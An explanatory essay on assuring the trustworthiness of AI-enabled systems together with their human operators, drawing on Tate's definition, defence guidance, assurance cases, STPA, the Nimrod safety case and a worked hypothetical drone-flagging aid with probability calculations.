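# Assuring the trustworthiness of AI-enabled systems including the human operator

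## What assurance covers when the operator is part of the system

An AI-enabled system is a product or weapon that combines an AI component with other software, hardware and an interface. Its operator is a person who runs it, supervises it or acts on its output while it is in use. Assuring such a system means giving the responsible authority, such as a regulator or military commander, enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit a stated use. Engineers developed many of their assurance methods for hardware and conventional software. Testing the machine alone can miss failures that arise from how it and the operator interact, even when the machine itself is sound.

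A self-driving car can crash even when every component works as designed. Suppose it drives without fault for three hours, then meets roadworks it cannot handle and sounds an alarm for the driver to take over. The driver, who has had nothing to do, looks up too late, and the car crashes. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, argues that a car that relies on people in this way cannot be trustworthy, because people are very bad at monitoring a task when they have nothing else to do. In his view, assurance needs to cover the whole sociotechnical system, which includes the machine, its operators, and their training, procedures, organisation and working conditions.

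### The three conditions

Tate treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree. Lightly reworded, his definition makes a system trustworthy to the extent that:

1. when people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what its makers intend;
2. when people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things;
3. when it works with the people its makers had in mind, those people dependably employ it correctly.

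Good performance and avoiding harm need separate conditions because a system can do its job and still cause harm. For example, a car may brake for every pedestrian, as its makers intend, but also brake hard for shadows on a motorway.

"Dependably" means more than performing well in a demonstration. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, traced an autonomous system's dependability to its decision processes: how it interprets sensor data, models its surroundings, weighs its goals, chooses an action and, in some cases, modifies its own logic after it enters service. The usual sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests is not enough to assure these processes. Operators present a similar difficulty because someone who handles a system well on a test day may handle it differently when tired, hurried or bored. Tate gives the example of AI aids that helped doctors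 find cancers in controlled experiments but did not bring the same benefit in clinics. He does not specify how dependable a system must be, which depends on the benefits and risks of using it, as the regulating authority sees them.

The words "when employed correctly" carry a lot of weight. They make the conditions on performance and harm conditional, so that neither of them covers what happens when people use the system wrongly. A little probability makes the gap visible. Write C for correct use on a given occasion and G for a good result, meaning that the system does its job and does no harm. Then

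P(C and G) = P(C) × P(G given C).

Technical testing estimates the probability of a good result when people use the system correctly. The condition on correct use concerns P(C), the probability that they do. Suppose a system gives a good result 99% of the time when used correctly, and its operators use it correctly 80% of the time. Correct use and a good result then occur together on about 79% of occasions. When operators use the system incorrectly, the result may still be good, but the technical tests don't show how likely that is. Raising correct use from 80% to 90% would add about ten percentage points to the 79%, while improving the machine from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one.

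A developer can also partly decide what "correctly" means. The maker of the self-driving car could write in the manual that the driver must watch the road at all times and take over within one second. Every late takeover would then count as incorrect use and would not count against the car on performance or harm. But hardly any driver could follow those instructions for hours, so the car would fail the condition on correct use. Without that condition, a developer could make almost any machine look trustworthy by making the instructions stricter.

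Tate's wording also ties trustworthiness to particular people. The same software might be trustworthy with experienced radiologists and untrustworthy with trainees, so evidence about correct use has to come from representative operators, meaning test participants with the same skills, experience and training as the people who will use the system. For some systems, the relevant people include many who never agreed to operate the system. Tate points out that the safety of a self-driving car depends heavily on how the drivers around it behave, which depends on what they expect the car to do.

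### Trust, reliance and assurance

People use "trust" to mean several different things. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the user's belief that the system will behave as expected in a scenario that carries some risk and uncertainty. It defines trustworthiness as the system's ability to meet the user's requirements in all the scenarios it was designed for. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. JFAC, a US defence body for hardware and software assurance, uses the word "trustwillingness" for a party's readiness to give trust, which helps distinguish that readiness from deserving trust.

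Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what people do. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. A common route to over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. People's reliance does not always match their trust. For example, a doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan may still sign it off at the end of a long shift. Reliance matters more for assurance because it leads to the harm or benefit, though Tate notes that team performance often depends directly on the operator's propensity to rely on the machine. That propensity changes as people watch the system work, grow familiar with it and learn by doing. The more complex the teamwork, the more chances people have to misjudge which tasks the machine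 can handle.

In Tate's terms, a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The level of assurance depends on whose trust the decision needs, how much confidence that party requires given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the available evidence justifies in that context. The evidence is usually presented in an assurance case, an explicit argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use.

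The last two determinants can differ widely even for a good system. Tate compares the present state of AI with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. An authority in that position can wait for better evidence or permit a narrower use for which the existing evidence is enough. Evidence about the machine alone, however extensive, does not justify confidence in the operators.

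A 2020 report by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz said military testing should build trust both with the commander who deploys a system and with the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it. Tate objects that these are two different needs. The commander needs assurance, while the Pentagon needs appropriate reliance from the operator, which depends on interface design, training and familiarisation as well as testing. A test report that satisfies the commander may therefore not affect how the operator uses the system.

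Other parties need different arguments. Vendors want to know about profit and liability, and regulators about compliance with laws and standards. The public may respond to things that no regulator would accept as evidence. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate observes that this was irrelevant to regulators, but that passengers might reasonably have taken it into account.

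### Why Tate denies that trust can be "built in"

Tate thinks developers cannot build any important kind of trust into an AI system, although executives and engineers often write that they must, usually by making the system transparent or able to explain itself. Trust is a state of other people, so developers cannot build it in on their own, as a watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch. Different people also come to trust a system in different ways. The explanation that best helps an operator decide when to override a machine will generally differ from the one that satisfies a regulator, and neither may reassure the public. Tate also argues that no known design method produces appropriate trust in advance, so developers often have to find out by trial and error, with the users, which ways of working and which forms of transparency lead people to rely on the system appropriately.

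Part of this dispute is about words. Tate quotes a 2016 chapter on the "Trust V", an approach to systems engineering, which compares trust to quality because both must be built in from the start and cannot be added later. Tate takes this to mean mostly that engineers should build systems that deserve trust, and he doesn't dispute that. He objects that the chapter leaves the choice of "trust methods" to negotiation between customers, users and contractors without describing how that negotiation would work. There is also a practical disagreement about whether developers can finish building trust into a system before operators have worked with it. If Tate is right, a programme needs to plan for operators to work with the system and to budget for changes afterwards. He argues this from the nature of trust and offers no experiment of his own.

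### Training the people or changing the design

The condition that the system is used correctly can be read in two ways. In the first, the organisation that fields the system supplies competent people by selecting them, training them and giving them procedures, and the condition holds if they then use the system correctly. In the second, the designer must produce a system that its intended operators are likely to use correctly, given how people behave.

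Whether an authority treats correct use as a matter of training or design affects what it does after a bad result. If drivers keep missing the takeover alarm, an authority that sees this as a training problem will check the course records and send the drivers for more instruction. One that sees it as a design problem will withhold permission until the car no longer requires drivers to take over, or sounds the alarm much earlier.

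Tate partly supports each reading. He lists training among the things appropriate reliance depends on. But he introduces the condition with systems that could work as intended and "that humans cannot interact with in the necessary ways", and his leading example is the bored driver. He also warns that the machine's side of every interaction is built into hardware and software, so later changes to training or the user interface cannot in general solve the problem. This leaves room for exceptions, such as an operator who misreads a symbol and can quickly learn what it means. But training seems unlikely to keep someone alert through hours of idleness.

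The readings are compatible if a system's design limits how well anyone can use it and training determines how close its operators come to that limit. In that case, evidence that operators completed a course shows rather little by itself. An authority would also need to know whether people who complete the course use the system correctly and, if they do not, whether the course or the machine is at fault.

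### Definitions that treat the operator differently

Several influential documents define trustworthiness or assurance without making correct use a condition. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST calls all seven "socio-technical system attributes", says measures of accuracy should consider how humans and AI work together, and includes responsible decisions by end users among the things that make operation safer. An assessor can therefore consider correct use under several headings, but none requires the assessor to establish it,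 and a developer could report on all seven without observing an operator at work. NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment in December 2026, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from inside the US defence establishment, comes closer to Tate's vocabulary. It bases assurance on a single top-level claim that a system operating within its defined scope will, throughout its life, produce the results its makers intend and create no unacceptable risks. This covers Tate's conditions on performance and harm almost exactly. The phrase about scope serves the same purpose as "when employed correctly", but the framework has no separate claim under which developers must show that operators will keep the system within its scope.

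The omission is easy to repair within the framework. Kapusta and colleagues ask developers to document expected use, foreseeable misuse and the interactions between AI and humans, and to break the top-level claim into smaller ones. A developer could make correct use one of those smaller claims and collect evidence for it, but the framework does not require this. Operator training appears only as an example of activities that might help maintain assurance after fielding, alongside periodic model retraining and system maintenance.

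The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) distinguishes more sharply between person and machine. It describes trust as a personal, human feature and trustworthiness as a feature of the system, which testers can measure more objectively. A trustworthy system performs effectively and is safe, secure, reliable, available and maintainable. People can understand it, it reports problems it cannot handle, and humans can take control when these qualities break down. Testers must also check whether the interface gives operators, maintainers, commanders and others what they need to do their jobs. These requirements cover much of what Tate asks of the design.

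Operators' experience, education, training and personality all affect trust, and the Department of Defense leaves military leaders to manage these differences during education, training and operation. Some of its recommended practices measure personal trust, but none is meant to improve it beyond what features of the system can do. There is a reasonable case for this division of labour, since commanders can change recruitment and the training schedule and a test team cannot. The risk is that testers certify the machine and commanders certify the people, but nobody has evidence about the two together. The guidebook also excludes business systems and decision aids that do not act physically, which widens the gap because a decision aid has an effect only through a person who accepts or rejects its advice.

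Elsewhere the Pentagon has paid more attention to the pairing of operator and system. In 2023 it set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. According to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, the centre aims to establish methods for assuring trustworthiness, with an emphasis on the interaction between humans and autonomous systems. Their own army laboratory was assigned to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled armaments. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), written for professional testers, goes further. It describes the idea of trustworthiness itself as centred on technology and turns instead to how people develop trust. That criticism applies more to definitions that cover only the system than to Tate's, which includes the operator's conduct in trustworthiness.

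*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a National Academies committee advising the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), quotes all three conditions of Tate's definition and recommends that the department adopt his framework as part of its testing practice. This advice appears in the body of the report but not in its numbered recommendations. The numbered recommendation on the subject calls for a definition of AI assurance that covers whether a system is trustworthy and appropriately explainable, ethical in its context, and fair to its users. It doesn't mention users' competence, so an official who worked only from the numbered list could satisfy it without addressing Tate's condition on correct use.

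The Air Force could gather evidence on whether that condition is met during operational testing. Developmental tests, as the National Academies describe them, check whether a system meets its technical specifications. Operational tests measure whether the whole system can accomplish its mission when representative personnel use it in realistic conditions. The National Academies committee also warned that the department's established sequence of tests, designed for aircraft and other hardware, does not work well for AI, which may need retraining and retesting after it enters service.

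### What the operator has to do

The meaning of correct use depends on how much the system does alone. The Department of Defense distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person must approve or reject each recommendation. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and intervenes when necessary. With a human out of the loop, the system acts with no human oversight.

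When an operator approves each action, correct use means telling good recommendations from bad ones, so over-reliance and under-reliance are visible in the operator's decisions. A supervisor may make no visible decision for hours, but must notice the rare occasion that calls for intervention and act in time. This is much harder to observe, because attentive and inattentive supervisors look the same until something goes wrong. When nobody oversees the system, correct use depends on whoever sets the task and judges beforehand whether the system is fit for it in that place and under those conditions. Even a capable system is used incorrectly if it is sent on an unsuitable mission.

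One system may move between these arrangements during a single trip. The Department of Defense gives the example of an unmanned ground vehicle that navigates alone on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew ahead, and signals for a remote operator to guide it through. Testers have to examine the vehicle with and without human involvement, including what it does when an expected intervention does not come. They also have to test the handovers, which the department says can be key to trustworthiness at critical moments. The ground vehicle's operator has time to look at the road because the vehicle stops before it calls for help, while the driver of the self-driving car has to take over as the car is moving.

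## Building an assurance case that includes the operator

A commander deciding whether to field an AI-enabled system may receive accuracy figures, course certificates and trial reports, and still not know whether together they justify fielding it. Tate wrote in *T&E of Cognitive EW* (2020), a briefing on testing AI-controlled electronic warfare systems, that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". In an assurance case, a team writes out the argument, stating what it believes about the system, why the evidence supports that belief, and what might prove it wrong.

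### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a tree of claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system and its surroundings. Sub-claims support the top claim, and each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims or on evidence, meaning an observation, measurement or experiment. For each claim, the team writes an argument explaining why the items below are enough to establish it. The team also states the context, the conditions under which it makes the claim. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI systems that act physically, the top claim should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who holds authority and what risk is acceptable.

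Engineers usually draw the tree in one of two notations, both from the 1990s. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came from the University of York. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) lists its elements as goals, strategies, solutions, contexts, assumptions and justifications. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the three elements in its name. A goal in GSN corresponds to a claim in CAE, a strategy to an argument and a solution to a piece of evidence, so a reader who knows one notation can follow the other.

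In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish inductive steps, where the sub-claims make the parent claim likely, from deductive steps, where the parent must be true if the sub-claims are. They favor deductive steps wherever possible, because inductive steps leave room for doubts to go unnoticed. A step that splits a claim into parts is deductive only if the list of parts is complete, so the team needs a "side claim", with its own evidence, that nothing is missing. Early in development, the team may not have that evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest entering an unsupported "something missing here" claim so that nobody forgets the gap.

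A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Suppose a team claims that operators are competent because they passed a course. If the team discovers that everyone passes, that is an undercutting defeater, because the claim may still be true but passing is no longer a reason to believe it. A trial in which graduates missed half of the AI's mistakes would be a rebutting defeater, since it is evidence that the claim is false. The team can answer a defeater by showing that it does not apply, or by changing the system or the case until it no longer does.

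Tate advises outlining the case before testing, then working backwards from the evidence it needs to the measurements that would produce that evidence, and then to the instruments and test facilities. This order matters for operators because a team that starts its case after the trials may find that nobody recorded where the operators were looking, which it cannot recover from the accuracy figures. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, also asserts that a system working with people in real time needs a more sophisticated case than a fully autonomous one. He offers no proof, but the claim makes sense because people add to both the situations that can arise and the factors that might affect the result.

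### A drone-flagging aid

A hypothetical system can illustrate what such a case would contain. Radar and cameras monitor the sky around an airbase, and an AI aid flags any track that might be a drone. An operator examines each flag and decides whether to order jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The aid cannot start the jammer itself. Jamming the wrong target could bring down a friendly drone.

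The top claim might be that the system is trustworthy enough to defend this airbase by day and night, except in fog. The claim would apply only to version 3 of the software, crews from the base's own air-defence unit, and no more than six flagged tracks at once. Following Tate's three conditions, the team splits this into claims that the system stops hostile drones when used correctly, that it avoids harming friendly aircraft, and that the crews dependably use it correctly.

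Detection rates and jamming trials can support the claims about performance and harm. For the claim about the crews, the team must first define correct use. Here it means comparing each flag with the camera picture, ordering jamming in time when the available information points to a hostile drone, leaving other aircraft alone, and jamming until the threat has ended. The team can then break the claim into seven testable parts.

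| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has a defined role | A written role, which operators and commanders describe in the same way when interviewed separately | The role covers flagged tracks only, so nobody looks for drones the aid misses | Give a named person the job of searching, and confirm in an exercise that this person does it |
| Suitable people fill the role | A selection standard and the records of those posted | The base fills night shifts with people who do not meet the standard | Compare every roster with the standard, and bar unqualified people from the post |
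| Training produces measured competence | Scores on unfamiliar tracks, some of which the aid has flagged wrongly | The aid was nearly always right in training, so trainees could pass by agreeing with it | Retest with many more of the errors that technical tests found |
| The interface shows what the operator needs | Trials in which operators explain what each flag rests on | The screen looks the same when the camera has failed and the aid is using radar alone | Add a sensor warning and test whether operators notice it |
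| Time and workload allow a real decision | Decision times and errors with six flags on the screen | An attack produces twenty flags at once | Test with twenty and add staff if needed, or keep the limit of six and plan another defence beyond it |
| Operators follow procedures | Logs in which operators open the camera picture before jamming | Operators open the picture without looking at it | Insert false flags during unannounced drills, with the jammer disconnected, and count how many the operators reject |
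| Operators stay competent after software updates | Retraining and test results for each version | The new version makes different mistakes, and old habits no longer suit it | Run both versions on the same tracks, and retest operators on those where the versions differ |

Some of this evidence concerns how the base prepares its operators, and some concerns what the operators then do. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), makes a similar distinction for machines between process-based assurance, which comes from how people develop them, and product-based assurance, which comes from examining the result. Assurance cases generally include both. A syllabus and an attendance list are process evidence about a crew, and they are so easy to collect that it is tempting to collect nothing else.

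Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to compare the two kinds. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Write c for the claim that an operator is competent and e for the evidence that the operator passed a test. One measure of the evidence's weight, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c)).

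The weight of a pass is zero when competent and incompetent people are equally likely to pass, and approaches one when almost nobody passes without being competent. Suppose that 95% of competent operators pass a written exam, but so do 80% of the others. The weight is 0.15/1.75, or about 0.09. If 85% of competent operators and 10% of the others pass a drill with false flags, the weight is 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. Passing the drill is much stronger evidence of competence, even though competent operators fail it more often than the exam. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgements. They think rough grades such as low, medium and high are enough to expose weak evidence.

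The rows of the table may also depend on one another. A single simulator trial could supply evidence about training, the interface and workload. If the simulator's drones are easier to see than real ones, all three claims weaken, although each appears to have its own support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for such common causes of failure.

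Software updates create a different difficulty. Suppose version 3 often mistakes birds over a nearby river for drones, and operators have learned to dismiss flags there. Version 4 corrects the fault, so flags over the river are now usually real, but operators may still dismiss them out of habit. The update may therefore have made the whole system, including its operators, worse even though it improved the machine. Because the top claim names version 3, the authority's permission should not carry over automatically to version 4. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), on the security of AI agents, observes that AI-driven change may come too fast for people to maintain assurance cases by hand. The airbase could install updates only as fast as it can retest its crews, but it would then run a version with known faults for longer.

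Even if all seven sub-claims are true, the crews may use the system wrongly. They might follow a procedure perfectly when the procedure is wrong, for example because it makes them wait for a commander's approval until the drone is too close to stop. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the step from the seven sub-claims to the claim about the crews is still inductive. The team needs a systematic way to look for what the list leaves out.

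### Finding unsafe actions and the beliefs behind them

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for ways a person or machine could give a dangerous command, including when no component has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats human controllers the same way as automatic ones, which makes the method useful for an assurance case that includes operators.

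The analysis has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. At the airbase, the losses would include damage from an attack and the loss of a friendly aircraft, and the hazards would be a hostile drone that nobody is countering and a friendly drone caught in the jamming. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who commands whom and what information comes back. The commander instructs the operator, the operator commands the jammer, and the aid, radar and cameras provide feedback. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work backwards to explain why someone would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one.

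A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it, gives it when it would cause a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Leveson and Thomas say these categories are provably complete. Analysts still have to identify the situations in which each could occur, with no guarantee of finding them all.

For a person, the explanation is often a false belief about what is happening. In STPA, a controller's beliefs are its process model, and Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why this model may not match reality. The controller may receive wrong information, misread or ignore correct information, receive information late or never, or need information that the system cannot supply. The drone operator could face all four problems.

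| Type of unsafe action | What the operator does | False belief | Where the belief comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not order jamming while a hostile drone approaches | The sky is clear, since there are no flags | The camera has failed, and the display has no warning for that |
| Wrongly given | Orders jamming when the only drone nearby is friendly | The drone is hostile | The list of friendly flights is out of date |
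| Too late | Orders jamming when the drone is already too close to stop | Half a minute remains | The distance on the screen lags behind the drone |
| Stopped too soon | Stops jamming while the drone can still regain its link | The drone has crashed, since its flag has gone | The aid has lost the track, and the operator misreads the missing flag |

An order can also come too early, for instance before a friendly drone has left the area. Continuing too long is dangerous if another friendly drone then arrives.

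Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts describe an unsafe action by the true state of the world and leave the operator's belief until the last step. One unsafe action can have several causes, and some involve no mistaken belief. An operator who has correctly identified a hostile drone may still order jamming too late because the procedure requires the commander's approval. If the analysts had written "the operator wrongly believes there is time" into the description of the action, they might have improved the display and never looked at the procedure.

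They also advise against removing an unsafe action from the list because a safeguard exists. In STPA, a decision aid's false flag stays on the list, along with the operator's failure to catch it, although developers may easily assume the flag is harmless because the operator will catch it. The analysts then turn each unsafe action into a rule, such as a requirement that the operator keep jamming until the drone has landed, crashed or left. From the missing-flag example, they might derive a requirement that the screen distinguish a lost track from a crashed drone. Each false belief is also a defeater for the assurance team to test, usually against the claim about the interface.

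The Department of Defense describes one trial of STPA, by Bowers and Thomas (2023), on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before its flight test, a team of experts applied STPA and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe was possibly unsafe. These findings are decent evidence that the earlier reviews had missed important problems, but weaker evidence for STPA in particular, since another fresh team using a different method might also have found many of them. The department notes that results vary with the analysts' skill, and that STPA does not directly estimate how likely an accident is.

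*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines each point where information passes between person and machine. Its example is an imaginary aid that suggests landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The questions include whether the aid's advice keeps changing and whether a controller can understand it in time. If the advice keeps changing or takes too long to understand, controllers may stop consulting the aid or accept advice they do not understand. A drone flag that flickered between "drone" and "bird" could have either effect. Requiring a larger change in the evidence before the label switches would steady it, but might delay recognition of a real drone. The paper does not measure how often such failures occur.

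### The Nimrod criticism

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had met a hot pipe in a bay without fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety, which should have caught the danger. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

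Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, restated the criticism for the nuclear industry. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed a Nimrod. None of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped to write the case, and very few knew it existed. Military safety cases in general were long and obscure, gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and sat on shelves once finished.

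The underlying problem was confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thinks the format encourages this bias, because authors who begin with the claim that a system is safe look for reasons to agree. He warned that GSN can become self-fulfilling, and that charts several yards long give false comfort.

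The XV230 accident is relevant to how people write assurance cases. It is not evidence about operator error, because the aircraft had no AI and its crew had no chance of controlling the fire. A contractor who wrote the drone system's case from the manuals would never learn that the night shift ignores flags over the river. Haddon-Cave recalls that the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that operators relied too much on outside experts to write their safety cases, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice.

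Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but he recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role. Sujan and colleagues (2016), writing in *Safety Science*, cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulator's tool. One of those studies was by Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Wilkinson, a risk consultant, replied to Leveson that major accidents are too rare to isolate the effect of safety cases. He added that mature regimes, such as the UK's, had already dealt with most of the known problems. The point about rarity is fair, but it also means that defenders of safety cases can't use accident statistics to support them. The Nimrod's safety case is a possible counterexample to the point about maturity because it was also British,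 although the military ran its own regime.

### Defeaters and dependability as a reply

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people building a case for a system are naturally at risk of confirmation bias. Good outside reviewers help, but they usually visit only periodically, and mostly near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the team to search for defeaters at every step and keep a written record, much as safety engineers keep a hazard log. The team asks whether each piece of evidence would fit the opposite claim equally well. It can also write a countercase, which is an assurance case arguing that the top claim is false. At the airbase, the team would assign someone to argue as strongly as possible that the crews misuse the aid, with the night rosters and the false flags that operators accepted as evidence.

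The team may stop when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts can stay if the team has examined and consciously accepted them. The Nimrod's safety case fails this test badly because it left many known risks unresolved.

A team that wants approval can list only the defeaters it knows how to answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and colleagues, includes personal bias among the possible defeaters, but someone still has to raise it. As a rough check, Dstl suggests that a team that has found no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of practitioners using defeaters against confirmation bias on real systems. This use shows that the method is workable, but not that it prevents accidents.

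The reply also deals with bias better than with paperwork. Recording every doubt and its answer makes a case longer, and the Department of Defense already lists time, resources and complexity among the drawbacks of assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby expect weighing the evidence to reduce some of this work, because a team that does so can leave out material that others would include "just in case". Haddon-Cave's recommendation on operators complements theirs, because the people who run the drone aid at night are well placed to say how it goes wrong, and asking them for defeaters would take little effort.

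Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* why testing cannot replace the argument. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again is only about 50%. Airliners must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. But if conventional assurance, which draws on knowledge of how the system works, gives 95% confidence that the system contains no relevant faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times the length of the test.

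That confidence requires near-complete understanding of the critical components, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers can understand. They call this the dependability perspective, and contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective that seeks assurance in the AI itself. Their use of "trustworthiness" is narrower than Tate's, which includes the people.

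The drone operator is in effect a guard on the aid, but nobody has near-complete understanding of a tired person at four in the morning. The designers could therefore add a conventional interlock that blocks jamming whenever a friendly aircraft's identification signal comes from the area. The operator's judgement would then matter less for friendly aircraft with a working transmitter, but just as much for those without one and for hostile drones that the operator fails to jam. The interlock would also create a new hazard, since an attacker might imitate the friendly signal. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise a similar limit for self-driving cars, where a guard may itself need AI to perceive other vehicles, and conclude that assurance needs both perspectives.

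### What US and York guidance asks about people

In the claims-based US framework from Kapusta and colleagues, operators are among the people who must be able to see how the developers justify their claims, and they provide feedback after fielding. Developers must also reassess the system after major changes, which would cover version 4 of the drone aid. The framework's suggested monitoring measurements cover the algorithm's performance, the operating environment, changes in the data, the system's health and signs of accidents, but not how often operators accept wrong advice. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in operators' acceptance of advice.

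The Department of Defense recommends the University of York's guidance on Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) for building assurance cases for autonomous systems with machine-learning components. At the airbase, AMLAS would help most with claims about how well the aid detects drones. The team would still need a separate argument about the crews.

In advice that Haddon-Cave endorsed, two York academics, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, recommended starting with operations, where the risks appear, and asking what information people need to manage them, including evidence of training. They thought a case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. Their approach gives operators a more central role than that of Kapusta and colleagues, who mention operator training only briefly.

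Attendance lists could pass as evidence of training under McDermid and Kelly's advice. Kapusta and colleagues leave it to developers to set the criteria by which others judge the case. An authority that wants proof of competence would therefore have to ask for it explicitly, for example by requiring crews to reject a stated share of false flags in unannounced drills.

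## Calculating how often operator and machine fail together

Drills with false flags show how often an operator catches the drone aid's false alarms, but not how many hostile drones get past both the aid and the operator. Suppose that the aid misses 10% of hostile drones and that an operator searching the sky without it misses 20%. (All the airbase figures in this section are invented.) Multiplying the two rates to get a team miss rate of 2% assumes that the operator accepts every correct flag and is as likely to find a drone the aid has missed as any other drone.

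### The team's miss rate

The aid either flags a hostile drone or misses it, and in both cases the operator may fail to act. Adding the two possibilities gives

P(team misses) = P(machine misses) × P(operator misses, given machine missed) + P(machine detects) × P(operator misses, given machine detected).

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses this equation to study doctors who read X-rays with a computer's help. The equation holds no matter how the operator behaves, because it only sorts the cases by whether the machine got them right.

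Suppose operators miss 60% of the drones the aid misses and wrongly dismiss 3% of its correct flags. The team then misses 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.087, or 8.7% of drones. That is more than four times the 2% from simple multiplication, and only slightly less than the 10% the aid would miss alone if every flag led to jamming.

Training that cut the share of unflagged drones that operators miss from 60% to 45% would lower the team's miss rate to 7.2%. Halving wrong dismissals, from 3% to 1.5%, would help almost as much, because the aid correctly flags nine drones in ten and operators can dismiss any of those flags. Even if the aid flagged every drone, the team would still miss 3% if operators kept dismissing 3% of correct flags.

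A crew could also lower its miss rate by jamming every drone, including friendly ones, so an authority needs the false alarm rate as well. The same kind of equation gives that rate.

### Why the errors coincide

Some drones are hard for both the aid and the operator to find. Suppose that a fifth of hostile drones are small and fly low over cluttered ground. The aid misses 40% of these and 2.5% of the rest, which averages out at the same 10%. An unaided operator misses 70% of them and 7.5% of the rest, which averages 20%. Even if the operator searches just as carefully when the aid is silent, both now miss the same drone 5.75% of the time:

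0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.075 = 0.0575.

So the operator misses 57.5% of the drones that the aid misses, without having become any less careful. Strigini and colleagues write the general result as

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(operator misses) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person. Here it is 0.0375. It would be negative if the aid did best on the drones that people find hardest, and the pair would then beat 2%.

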